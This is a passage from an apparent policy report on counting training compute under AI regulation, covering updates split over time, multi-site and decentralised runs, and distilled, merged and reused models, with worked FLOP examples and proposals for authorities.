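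Evaluations between updates can show how the developer made its decisions. If tests of the second version revealed poor performance in medicine, and the developer then collected medical data for the third, it probably didn't plan the third update's content in advance. An authority can check whether the test results came before the order for data and chips. If the developer ordered the same amount of computation for each update before seeing any results, the evaluations had little influence on the total computation.

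But a developer can know roughly how much compute it will use for updates before it decides what they will contain. Companies often reserve resources for problems they expect but can't yet describe. So evidence that an update responded to a new fault is good evidence against a single training plan, but it doesn't prove that the developer was surprised to cross the compute threshold.

The training records may also show that the updates were one long run split into parts. If each update continued with the same general data, optimiser state and learning-rate schedule, the developer was probably continuing its pre-training. A change in data and a fresh schedule would more likely indicate a separate training stage. Neither pattern is conclusive alone, since a developer may restart the schedule for technical reasons, or continue it because new text has become available.

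Even clear proof that a developer planned the whole series from the start doesn't prove structuring, because planning updates is good engineering. But if that developer estimated compute only for the base model, it deprived the Commission of months of warning. To decide whether this was deliberate, the authority would have to find out why the developer left the updates out of its estimate.

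## Judging training spread over several sites

Developers can split the training of one model between sites as well as over time, with chips in different buildings or on different continents training it at the same time. Each site has its own operator, power supply and records, and often only the developer has figures for the whole run.

### Four arrangements that look alike

| Arrangement | Common reason | Who can work out the total |
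|---|---|---|
| One company links its own data centres | No single site has enough power or chips | The company |
| One customer rents from several cloud companies | No single provider has enough chips free | The customer |
| Institutions use federated learning, training a shared model while each keeps its data | Law or confidentiality keeps the data in place | The coordinator, if members report their work |
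| Volunteers pool chips over the internet | No participant could pay for the run alone | The organiser, if it logs the contributions |

The usual terms add to the confusion because papers use them differently. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey, applies "decentralised" both to Meta's training of Llama 3 on its own clusters and to INTELLECT-1, a model trained with chips from 30 contributors. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* uses "decentralised" only for community projects with no central coordinator, and "distributed" for runs that one organisation coordinates across distant sites. This second usage is more useful to a regulator because it depends on whether somebody is in charge.

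All four arrangements use several sites at once. If a developer instead leaves one site and continues at another, it has stopped and resumed a run, and the records of the move matter more than the methods described here.

### From constant to occasional exchange

In ordinary data-parallel training, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and uses a different batch of data to calculate gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same update, so the copies remain identical. No group can start the next step until the slowest one has finished.

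Averaging gradients across participants at every training step requires very fast connections. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that the gradients take up about as much space as the model's parameters, and that the usual averaging method sends roughly twice that amount over each participant's connection each time. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is about 290 gigabytes. The fastest links inside a data centre can carry this in under a second, but a 5-gigabit-per-second connection between cities would need nearly eight minutes. The calculation for the step might take less than one minute.

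Low-communication training reduces the traffic by letting each site work alone for longer. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe how this works in DiLoCo, a method developed at Google DeepMind:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and trains on its own share of the data for a set number of local steps.
2. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights.
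3. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared weights.
4. Every site loads the updated weights and starts the next round.

If θ is the starting value of a weight and θ₁ to θₖ are its values at k sites after local training, the average difference is

Δ = ((θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θₖ)) / k

Suppose a weight starts at 10, and two sites move it to 8 and 9. The differences are 2 and 1, which average 1.5, and subtracting that from 10 gives 8.5. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which moves a weight further if it has been changing in the same direction over several rounds.

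INTELLECT-1's developers used 100 local steps per round and sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32. Together, these choices cut the traffic by a factor of 400.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version in which the groups no longer pause training to exchange updates. A central synchroniser collects updates from whichever groups are ready. A group that fails misses some updates and catches up later.

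Federated learning typically uses the same cycle of local training and averaged updates, but does so to keep the training data where it is. Several hospitals might each train a copy of a model on their own patient records and send only the updates to a coordinator, so that the shared model learns from all the records.

### Why developers spread a run out

Developers of the largest models are most likely to cite power as their reason for spreading training over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* puts the demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that 5 gigawatts is difficult to supply in one place and easier to supply across several counties or states. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized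 training solve AI's power problem?*, researchers outline a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but they expect developers to expand single sites to several gigawatts first.

The same reason is much less convincing for a model just above the European threshold. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 5,000 of them use about 3.5 megawatts, plus power for cooling and other equipment. At 40% of peak speed, they would perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 69 days. A developer training at that scale could still face a local limit, such as a data centre with no spare capacity, but should be able to show it.

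A shortage of chips is a plausible reason for spreading training over several sites at any scale. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a company that uses spare chips whenever they become available. Four groups of chips trained throughout, and another twelve joined part of the time. With the total computation held fixed, the extra groups cut the training time by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary data-parallel training. The researchers also combined two generations of Google's chips in one run without a loss of quality. A company that works this way will leave records of many short workloads on different hardware.

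With low-communication training, a company also doesn't have to build special network links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), published on Google's website, reports a simulation with eight data centres in which ordinary data-parallel training needed 198 gigabits per second and the newer method needed 0.84.

Separating the sites also limits the damage from failures. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With the chips in eight independent groups, 88% of the available time went into useful training, compared with 58% for a data-parallel system that could continue without its failed machines and 27% for one that couldn't. The researchers also trained real models under simulated failures and found no meaningful loss of quality.

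Confidentiality is another reason to spread training over several sites, and it concerns the data rather than the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* gives conversations, car telemetry and CCTV recordings as examples of data that owners hesitate to hand over. Institutions in several countries can also cooperate without moving data across borders, so each country keeps control of its own data.

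All of these are good reasons to spread training over several sites, but none of them prevents a developer from reporting the total.

### Multi-site runs since 2024

Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in late 2024, using up to 14 machines with eight H100 chips each. The machines were in as many as eight data centres on three continents and exchanged updates about every 38 minutes. The median exchange took 103 seconds within the United States, 382 seconds with Europe included, and 469 seconds worldwide, so the share of time spent on training fell from 95.7% to 85.6% and then 83%.

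Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what they call the largest run of this kind up to March 2026. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took 70 seconds to exchange updates.

Avraham and colleagues organised Pluralis-8B, a training run on 330 machines, mostly consumer hardware, that volunteers connected over the internet. Over 40 days, the organisers recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures.

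| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Computation (6 × N × D) | Between exchanges | Reported efficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 38 minutes | 83% of time spent training, worldwide |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 20 minutes | 94.5% of time spent training |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | No pause; weights averaged in the background | 63% as efficient as a central H100 cluster |

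The last figure isn't comparable with the other two. It measures how many tokens the volunteers' chips processed relative to their combined computing power, while the others measure only how much time the exchanges took.

Companies reveal less about training across their own sites. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, but the distances between the sites are not public. Douillard reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that training ran more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. Aigazine, a news site, reports that Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96% of normal speed, a figure it attributes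 to Nvidia's developer blog.

Covenant-72B's computation was about one twenty-first of the European threshold. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the computation used in training over the internet grows about twentyfold a year, which would close the gap in about a year. But Covenant-72B used only eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which was described in a report about 15 months earlier. At that pace, closing the gap would take nearly two years. Epoch AI thinks internet projects are unlikely to gather as much computation as the leading companies this decade, but they could pass a fixed legal threshold much sooner.

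### Why honest runs raise flags

Seferis and Fist argue that a training run normally "should not exchange any data to the outside world". They would therefore treat a workload as suspicious if it looks like training and exchanges data with outside machines. They list federated and decentralised training among the threats their method should detect.

All four arrangements fit this description. A group of hospitals legally required to keep patient records on site would look suspicious from the first exchange of updates. So would a company that links two of its own buildings, if the monitor treats each building as a separate system. The customer using several clouds is in the most awkward position, because Seferis and Fist describe almost exactly that set-up as a form of structuring.

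The cited experiments used models of up to one billion parameters, while Covenant-72B has 72 billion. DiLoCo has since become an ordinary engineering technique, and AMD, a chipmaker, publishes a tutorial on using it to train beyond a single cluster. Using DiLoCo is therefore very weak evidence that a developer wants to avoid a rule.

If a screen flags every workload that trains and exchanges data, it will flag nearly all honest multi-site runs along with the dishonest ones. If one multi-site run in 50 involves structuring and the screen flags all 50, the chance that any given one involves structuring is still one in 50. An authority would learn more by comparing the observed exchanges with what the developer declared in advance.

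The authority still has reason to look, because *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that these methods could make large runs harder to monitor.

### Two sites below the limit, one model above it

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters at two sites, each with 2,500 H100 chips. Each site processes 10 trillion tokens in 69 days, so its computation is

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

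Two sites have trained one model on 20 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is over the limit of 10^25. If a monitor at each site compares only the local total with the limit, both monitors will correctly report that their site is below it.

If two sites are each below the limit of 10^25, this shows only that their combined total is below 2 × 10^25. With n sites, it shows only that the total is below n times the limit. An authority therefore can't tell from the separate verdicts whether the combined total is within the limit. It needs to know how much compute each site used, or to set a smaller limit for each site.

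If two sites each stayed within an allowance of 5 × 10^24, their total couldn't exceed 10^25. But a run with 6 × 10^24 at one site and 3 × 10^24 at the other would fail the check, even though its total is only 9 × 10^24. Developers often have unequal sites, so these allowances would cause many false alarms.

The three-way verdict described earlier handles the case better. If a site is part of a joint run and the other site's figure is missing, the upper total is unknown, so the correct verdict is "unresolved". It changes to "over the limit" when the second figure arrives. This works only if someone tells the monitor that a second site exists.

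The authority also has to know how the developer divided the training. In the example, both sites have the same 100 billion parameters and different data, so the authority adds the tokens and counts the parameters once. In Pluralis-8B, each machine held one of seven successive stages of the model and every token passed through all seven, so the authority would have to add the stages' parameters and count the tokens once.

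Chip-hours can overstate the compute used when the hardware is slow or poorly connected. If the machines in a volunteer run process 63% as many tokens as a central cluster of the same nominal power, an estimate based on normal efficiency will be about 1.6 times the true figure. A run of 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP would then appear to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

Some of the work may also never reach the model. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round of training Covenant-72B, but the organisers' software accepted only 16.9. If all participants did equal amounts of work, their chips performed about 44% more computation than was used to update the model. Under the default rule of Erben and colleagues, the rejected updates would not count, but the organiser would need a record of the rejections.

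### Who has to do the adding

A cloud company can add up the compute used at the two sites only if it hosts both and knows they belong together. Otherwise, the total depends on providers sharing their reports, which they so far do only in part.

The developer is in a much better position to know the total. It chose the size of the model and the amount of data, and its own software combines the updates from the sites. The developer therefore has to be responsible for adding up the computation, and the rule should specify that computation counts wherever it takes place. A provider can check one site's share, but it shouldn't have to certify a total that it can't measure.

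The developer can also estimate the total computation before it knows who will take part. The organisers of Covenant-72B planned for a target number of tokens, and when fewer participants than expected joined, they extended the schedule to reach it. The planned computation stayed about the same even though the participants changed throughout. Prime Intellect left the number of tokens for INTELLECT-1 more open because it didn't know how many chips contributors would offer. An organiser in that position can make a low and a high estimate and revise them during the run.

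### Who counts as the developer in a consortium

When several organisations develop a model together, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider. Depending on the case, the provider may instead be the consortium, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Freshfields.

Suppose the two sites in the example belong to different companies. Company A designed the model and runs the server that averages the updates, while company B supplies chips and data. A is then the likely provider and has to include B's 6 × 10^24 FLOP in its estimate, so B should give A an accurate figure. If the companies make all the decisions jointly, the consortium itself may be the provider. The partners should then agree in writing on who will notify the Commission, because otherwise each may honestly believe the other has done so.

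Neither company should be able to rely on the one-third test for later modifications, because both have trained the same model from the start.

Volunteer projects make the coordinator harder to identify. Avraham and colleagues emphasise that no single party owns the cluster used to train Pluralis-8B or has the complete weights. A rule that defined the developer as whoever has the complete weights would therefore find no developer for this model. But a single service, the Authorizer, admits every machine to the run, checks its software and assigns it to a stage of the model. Pluralis, the company behind the project, also hosts the services that save checkpoints and monitor progress. A regulator could reasonably treat Pluralis as the coordinator because it controls how the run works.

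The organisers of Covenant-72B had similar control. Their software scored the participants' updates and selected which to use. When progress slowed late in the run, they reduced the size of the updates to the shared weights. They also fine-tuned the finished model. Somebody who can change the settings for everyone can also calculate the total compute and file a notice.

By contrast, a volunteer who lends eight chips usually has no influence over the design and knows only about their own share of the training. If every contributor were responsible, dozens or hundreds of people would have to test the same model, and most of them would have no means of doing so.

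Some projects aim to remove the coordinator, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* found that none had done so by mid-2025. If one succeeds, the Commission could still look for whoever makes the model available on the European market. If nobody does that either, it would be unclear whom the rule applied to, and counting the computation more accurately would not solve the problem.

### Records that support an honest account

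A power contract is useful if it shows that the first site had no spare power when the developer chose the second. A refusal from the grid operator, or a data centre lease with a fixed capacity, can show the same thing. The authority can compare the shortfall with the power the additional chips would have drawn. But a lack of power doesn't explain why a developer would rent the second site through a subsidiary with a different name.

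Data-protection duties can explain why training took place where the data was held. The developer should be able to name the law or contract and the data it covers. If patient records make up 2% of the training text and the rest comes from public websites, the duty explains very little of why training was split between sites. It also doesn't justify withholding the total amount of compute used, since no one could learn anything about an individual patient from the number of computing operations run at a hospital.

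A published protocol lets outsiders check the developer's arithmetic. In Covenant-72B, each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per local step, and a round had 30 steps. With an average of 16.9 participants, a round covered about 200 million tokens and took roughly 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. An authority that knows the number of rounds can keep a running total of the compute used. Prime Intellect went further and published its code, intermediate checkpoints and a live dashboard for INTELLECT-1.

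These publications also have limits as evidence. The developer produces its own dashboard, so the authority should compare it with chip-hours from at least some of the sites. A published method shows how a run works but not why the developer chose it. A company that uses the same public software in private should not be credited with someone else's openness.

A list of partners, with each one's share of the computation, makes it easy to add up the sites. Such a list may be incomplete for innocent reasons when the project relies on volunteers. Prime Intellect's acknowledgements mix company names with pseudonyms, and Lidin and colleagues could count only registrations, which can change hands. Even if names are missing, the authority can still calculate the total from the size of the model and the number of tokens.

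The authority can expect much more from a consortium of two companies. Their agreement should specify both sites, who combines the updates, how much each site will compute and why the work is divided that way. Dividing the work in proportion to the chips at each site has an obvious engineering reason. If each partner agreed to stop at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and its chips then stood idle, the authority should ask who proposed that figure and why.

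## Judging distilled, merged and reused models

Developers can also save computation by building on an existing model. They may use its weights, the probabilities it calculates or the text it generates. The new model then takes less computation to train than its abilities would suggest, so the compute rule has to specify how much of the older model's computation counts toward the new model's total.

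### Learning from a teacher

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Developers usually do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a student with 33 billion parameters needs about a fifteenth as much computation as a teacher with 500 billion. A company with millions of users would want that saving even if no compute rule existed.

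One way to distil a model uses the teacher's probabilities. Given the start of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In ordinary training, the student learns only from the token that did come next. In distillation, it can learn from the teacher's whole list of probabilities. A common measure of the gap between the two models is

L = Σ p × ln(p / q)

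where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers all possible next tokens. Suppose there are three, to which the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is then about 0.085, and it falls to zero only when the two lists agree. From this single example the student learns that the first token is likely and also that the second is twice as likely as the third.

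The teacher can also write text, which the student trains on like any other text. If the teacher writes the first token, the loss is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. This loss depends only on the student's probability for that token, so each example carries less information. But the developer doesn't need access to the teacher's calculations and can buy the text through an online service. Pistillo and Villalobos mention Orca, a 2023 model with 13 billion parameters that learned from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

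Related methods exist for reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error. In kickstarting, a trained agent guides a new one, which can eventually surpass it. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the new agent needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch. Reincarnation, which reuses the training of earlier agents in other ways, saved a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 when it was to surpass it. A developer trying to surpass its best existing model should therefore expect the smaller saving.

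### Reusing weights

A developer can also start training from existing weights instead of random numbers, which is called a warm start. Fine-tuning is the most familiar case.

A developer that wants a larger model can enlarge one it already has. It copies the trained parameters into part of the new model and fills the rest with new parameters, which it may derive from the old ones. For example, it can duplicate an internal unit whose output has a weight of 0.8 and give each copy a weight of 0.4. The enlarged model then produces the same outputs as the old one but has more parameters to train.

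In merging, the developer combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. A weight that is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another averages to 0.4 in the merged model. The models usually have to share a base model, because the weights of unrelated models don't correspond to each other.

The savings in the table come from Pistillo and Villalobos's survey of research published up to 2024. Much of that research used models far smaller than those near a legal threshold, so the figures are only a rough guide to current practice.

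| Technique | What the new model takes | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Probabilities or text | 60% less computation for the same performance, in one set of experiments |
| Kickstarting | Guidance from a trained agent | About 10 times fewer steps |
| Reincarnation | Earlier training of an agent | 10 to 15 times to match it, 2 to 5 times to surpass it |
| Enlargement | Weights of a smaller model | 20 to 76% |
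| Merging | Weights of several models | No figure, though the merge itself takes almost no computation |

### Whether the teacher's computation counts

Suppose a developer trains the student with 33 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. This takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European limit. If the teacher, with its 500 billion parameters, calculates probabilities for every one of those tokens, its share is

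2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP

Running the teacher therefore takes five times as much compute as training the student, although nobody changes the teacher's weights. In general, the ratio is the teacher's size divided by three times the student's, so even a teacher three times as large as the student doubles the total compute.

Erben and colleagues would count this work. They include the computation a frozen teacher (one that no longer learns) uses to produce signals for the student, but not the computation used to train the teacher. The example then comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the limit. For the preference training of Tülu 405B, they likewise count the computation a frozen copy of the model used to calculate probabilities for each pair of answers, which makes up a quarter of the stage's total.

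Their reason is that such signals are specific to the model in training and useless to others. That is true of Tülu, but not of every kind of distillation. A frozen teacher that reads a fixed text gives the same probabilities whatever the student has learned, and the developer could save them for its next student. Erben and colleagues propose deciding doubtful cases by whether the signals depend on the model's current state. The frozen teacher's work wouldn't count under that test, yet they list a teacher's probabilities among the things to include. The test gives a clearer answer when the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, because the scores then depend on the student's current mistakes. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that distillation needs specialised consideration, and a legislator would do better to name it in the rule than to leave it to the general test.

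The European Commission probably reaches the same total. Its guidelines don't mention the teacher's probabilities, but they include computation that contributes to a model's capabilities unless an exception applies. The exception for distillation covers only the computation used to train the teacher.

Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would produce absurd results, though leaving it out seems odd because the student's abilities come from that training. Training a student with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP. If its teacher were Llama 3.1 405B, counting the teacher's training would add 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the student's developer would have the same duties as the developer of a frontier model. Erben and colleagues add that even if developers disclosed everything, nobody could work out how much of a teacher's training had contributed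 to better data for the student.

The compute used for the teacher's inference can also be hard to measure. If another company runs the teacher behind an online service, the student's developer doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has or which chips it uses. The developer can record how many tokens it received and estimate the compute from that count and the teacher's likely size. An authority should accept a reasonable estimate, because the developer cannot obtain the true figure.

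### When the teacher writes the training data

The two approaches differ most over synthetic data, the text that models write for other models to train on. Erben and colleagues don't count the generation of reusable data, while the Commission counts it, including discarded samples, if the data stays private. The Commission follows recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards cumulative computation. Erben and colleagues mention the recital as a qualification to their recommendation.

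Suppose the teacher in the example generates one trillion of the student's 10 trillion training tokens and the rest come from the web. Generating that one trillion takes 10^24 FLOP. If the developer keeps only the best tenth of the teacher's output, the teacher has to generate 10 trillion tokens, which takes 10^25 FLOP.

| What the teacher does | Total under Erben and colleagues' proposal (FLOP) | Total under the Commission's guidelines (FLOP) |
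|---|---:|---:|
| Gives probabilities for all 10 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | Probably 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Writes one trillion private tokens, all kept | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Writes 10 trillion private tokens, one trillion kept | 2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Writes 10 trillion public tokens, one trillion used | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |

The student in the third row trains on the same amount of text as in the second, but the developer has to notify the Commission because it was more selective. Erben and colleagues object to this kind of result. One developer may choose the best of ten answers and another the best of a hundred, so the computation behind a synthetic example varies. Text by human writers requires no such computation. A data set may also draw on many sources. They give the example of UltraFeedback, a collection of preference data from 17 models, many of whose developers have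 not disclosed their computation.

The Commission's answer to the point about selection is that the developer couldn't have found the best tenth without generating the rest. Without the Commission's rule, a developer could also easily lower the total by replacing training computation with ever more careful filtering.

The exception for public data depends on whether the data is published, which has no bearing on the model's abilities. A developer could publish its synthetic text and subtract 10^25 FLOP from its total without changing the model. The Commission explains that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That is a good reason to exempt a developer that found the text on the web, but a weak reason to exempt the developer that generated it and knows how much compute that took. An authority shouldn't treat publication as suspicious, because researchers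 have other reasons to share data, but a revised rule could limit the exception to text that somebody else generated.

Developers who want to comply need to record which model generated the data, how many tokens it generated and how many they kept. Many will have no record of samples discarded before August 2025, when the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. A missing log from that time is ordinary, and the developer can use its filtering rules to estimate how much was discarded.

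### Treating a small student as a large model

Pistillo and Villalobos go further and suggest lowering the threshold for distilled, kickstarted and reincarnated models by a factor equal to the compute saving, which they put at up to about 10. With a factor of 10, the European limit for such models would be 10^24 FLOP and the American one 10^25. The student in the example, trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, would be at twice the lowered European limit.

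The factor of 10 is based largely on how much smaller students are than their teachers. TinyBERT, a small language model, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT, and DistilBERT is 40% smaller. But training computation also depends on the number of training tokens. If a student has a tenth of the teacher's parameters and trains on five times as many tokens, its training takes half as much computation as the teacher's.

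A fairer comparison is with a model that performs equally well but was trained without a teacher. The distillation experiments in the table used this comparison, and a saving of 60% corresponds to a factor of 2.5. With that factor, the student in the example counts as a model of 5 × 10^24 FLOP and stays below the limit. Whether the student exceeds the limit therefore depends on whether the factor is 2.5 or 10, and the evidence for either figure comes from models that are several years old. Pistillo and Villalobos call for more research because most of the underlying experiments were not designed to measure compute savings.

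Combining the adjustment with a rule that counts the teacher's inference would also count the same help twice. In the example, the figure for a model with 33 billion parameters would rise from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the training computation of Llama 3.1 405B.

Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their proposal would burden few companies, since fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. That count is out of date, because tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP by April 2026. They also concede that distillation is cheap enough for the number to grow, and note that a team of six developed Orca. A lower compute limit for student models is too imprecise to be the basis of a fine, but it may still be useful as a reason to test a model's abilities, and the Commission could then designate the model if the results justified it.

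### The distillation clause that New York removed

Another of their proposals would apply the rule to a student whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, however little computation the student itself used. New York came close to adopting this. New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B*, the first version of the RAISE Act, defined knowledge distillation as the use of a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". As Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows, a model distilled from a frontier model would have counted as a frontier model if the distilled model's computation cost more than $5 million.

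The final law has no such clause. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, reports that the amended version signed on 27 March 2026 removed it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later modifications that the developer makes to an earlier model. Its definition doesn't mention distillation. California's definition, reproduced by Counsel Stack, uses the same words, and *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill from July, has a nearly identical one.

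A student that starts from random weights is hard to describe as a modification of its teacher. Under these definitions, it is a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. The answer could differ if the developer made the student by removing layers from the teacher and retraining the rest, because the student would then have inherited weights.

The deleted clause would also have left gaps. It applied only to students that were smaller than their teachers and about as capable. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP cost roughly $7 million in 2024, so the $5 million minimum corresponded to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The student in the example would have cost about $1.4 million, so the clause would not have covered it. But a minimum of this kind does keep a frontier model's duties from applying to a tiny student, and a legislator who wants to cover distillation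 could start from New York's first draft.

Without such a clause, much depends on whether the rule covers the teacher itself. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it and sells only a student below the threshold. New York's law covers this teacher because it defines a frontier model by its training, whether or not the model is released. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using such models internally. Coverage in Europe is less certain. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the developer could argue that it had nothing to notify. The developer may also have an innocent reason not to release the teacher, since a very large model can be too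 expensive to offer to customers.

### Adding up enlarged and merged models

Enlargement is the easier case because the new model contains the old one. If a model has N₁ parameters while it processes D₁ tokens, and N₂ parameters while it processes another D₂, the total is

C = 6 × (N₁ × D₁ + N₂ × D₂)

If a model has 10 billion parameters for the first trillion training tokens and 100 billion for the next 10 trillion, counting each stage separately gives 6.06 × 10^24 FLOP. An authority that multiplied the final size by all the tokens would get 6.6 × 10^24, about 9% too much. Developers sometimes freeze the old parameters and train only the new ones, in which case Erben and colleagues count four operations for each frozen parameter instead of six. If half the parameters were frozen throughout the second stage, that stage's FLOP count would fall by a sixth.

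Pistillo and Villalobos would also lower the limit for enlarged models. They suggest a European limit of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest compute saving they list, 76%. That saving comes from an image model, but the largest they list for a language model is 60%, which would correspond to a limit of 4 × 10^24.

When merged models share a base, adding up their training totals counts the base more than once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, makes ten copies and trains each on a different subject with another 5 × 10^24. Each model's total is 9 × 10^24, which is below the limit. The developer then averages the ten models into one. Their totals add up to 9 × 10^25, but this counts the base ten times. Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the ten specialisations, which gives 5.4 × 10^25. The Commission includes the computation behind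 all the weights that go into a merged model. Its guidelines don't discuss a shared base, but counting it once is the sensible reading, because the developer trained it only once.

A developer can also join the ten models without averaging them, by using them as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model keeps several groups of parameters side by side and uses only some of them for each token. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest part in this case, so ten models of 10^25 FLOP each come to 10^25 rather than 10^26. They reason that the combined model mainly draws on abilities its parts already have. They compare it to an ensemble, where software passes each question to the most suitable of several separate models, and for which they don't add up computation at all.

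In the example, this method gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the total for averaging and below the European limit. The developer would therefore have to submit a notification if it averaged the ten models, but not if it placed them side by side. Erben and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone hides computation this way or that it would be an efficient way to build a model, and would reconsider if such evidence appeared.

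In Europe, the safer default is to add up the training compute of all the models in a merge, counting any shared base once. This will sometimes overstate what the merged model can do, but a provider above the limit can present evidence that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities. If the rule counted only the largest part, and that part was below the limit, nobody would have to tell the Commission about the model, and the Commission would have to discover its abilities by other means.

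An authority can't rely on outside monitoring to find merged models. The ten specialised runs exchange nothing while they train, and the developer only has to combine the finished weights at the end. At a terabyte per model, the weights total ten terabytes, far below the limit of about a petabyte worked out earlier for linking parallel workloads. Averaging them takes a few operations per parameter and could run on an ordinary server. Honest developers will leave the same traces, because letting separate teams specialise a model independently is convenient. The useful records are a hash of each model that went into the merge, its total training compute and the proportions in which the developer combined the models.

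### Copying a teacher without permission

A developer may also distil a model whose owner has forbidden it, for example in the terms of an online service. The developer may then owe the owner compensation, even if it has nothing to declare under a compute rule. Breaking a compute rule is a separate wrong, and a company that distils its own model may still have to submit a notification, although it needs nobody's permission.

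The quantities are also very different. Suppose a company secretly collects ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each from a rival's model with 500 billion parameters. The operation is large, and the rival would have good reason to object, but generating the answers takes only 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the European limit. Training a student with 33 billion parameters on them takes another 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

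To prove unauthorised copying, a rival would look at who opened the accounts, what they asked and how often, whereas an authority applying a compute rule needs the student's size, its training tokens and the amount of text the teacher wrote. A complaint from the rival can help with the last of these, because the rival's records may show how many tokens it supplied. But the complaint doesn't establish that the developer avoided a threshold, and an authority shouldn't treat it as evidence of structuring.

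The accused developer may reply that it never used the rival's service and that the rival's text in its data came from the public web. This can be hard to disprove because, as Erben and colleagues point out, it is difficult to tell whether a data set contains synthetic text and which model wrote it.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

When a developer denies having reused a model, an authority may want to examine the models themselves. It can do this by comparing either their weights or their outputs.

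Weight tests work because two models that start from different random numbers end up with different weights even if they behave alike, while fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. In the *Training Leaves Traces* experiments described earlier, such a test clearly separated altered copies from unrelated models but couldn't do the same for distilled students.

Output tests give both models the same questions and compare the answers. They can detect distillation, since the distilled students usually made the same top prediction as their teacher. But models can also agree because they trained on similar text or learned from the same third model. Two students of one teacher may closely resemble each other even if neither developer has used the other's work.

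Under a compute rule, a match in weights has different consequences from a match in outputs. Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model from scratch with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a weight test shows that the model descends from one that took 8 × 10^24. The true total is 1.2 × 10^25, and the developer should have notified the Commission. If only the outputs match, the older model may have been a teacher, whose training doesn't count. The authority can then ask whether the developer left out the teacher's inference, but it has no reason to add the 8 × 10^24.

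As with flags, even a very accurate test can mislead an authority that searches widely. Pistillo and Villalobos report that Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, a search through all of them would produce about 1,000 false matches, and the true parent, if there was one, would be hard to find among them. A match is much stronger evidence if the authority had a particular parent in mind before it ran the test.

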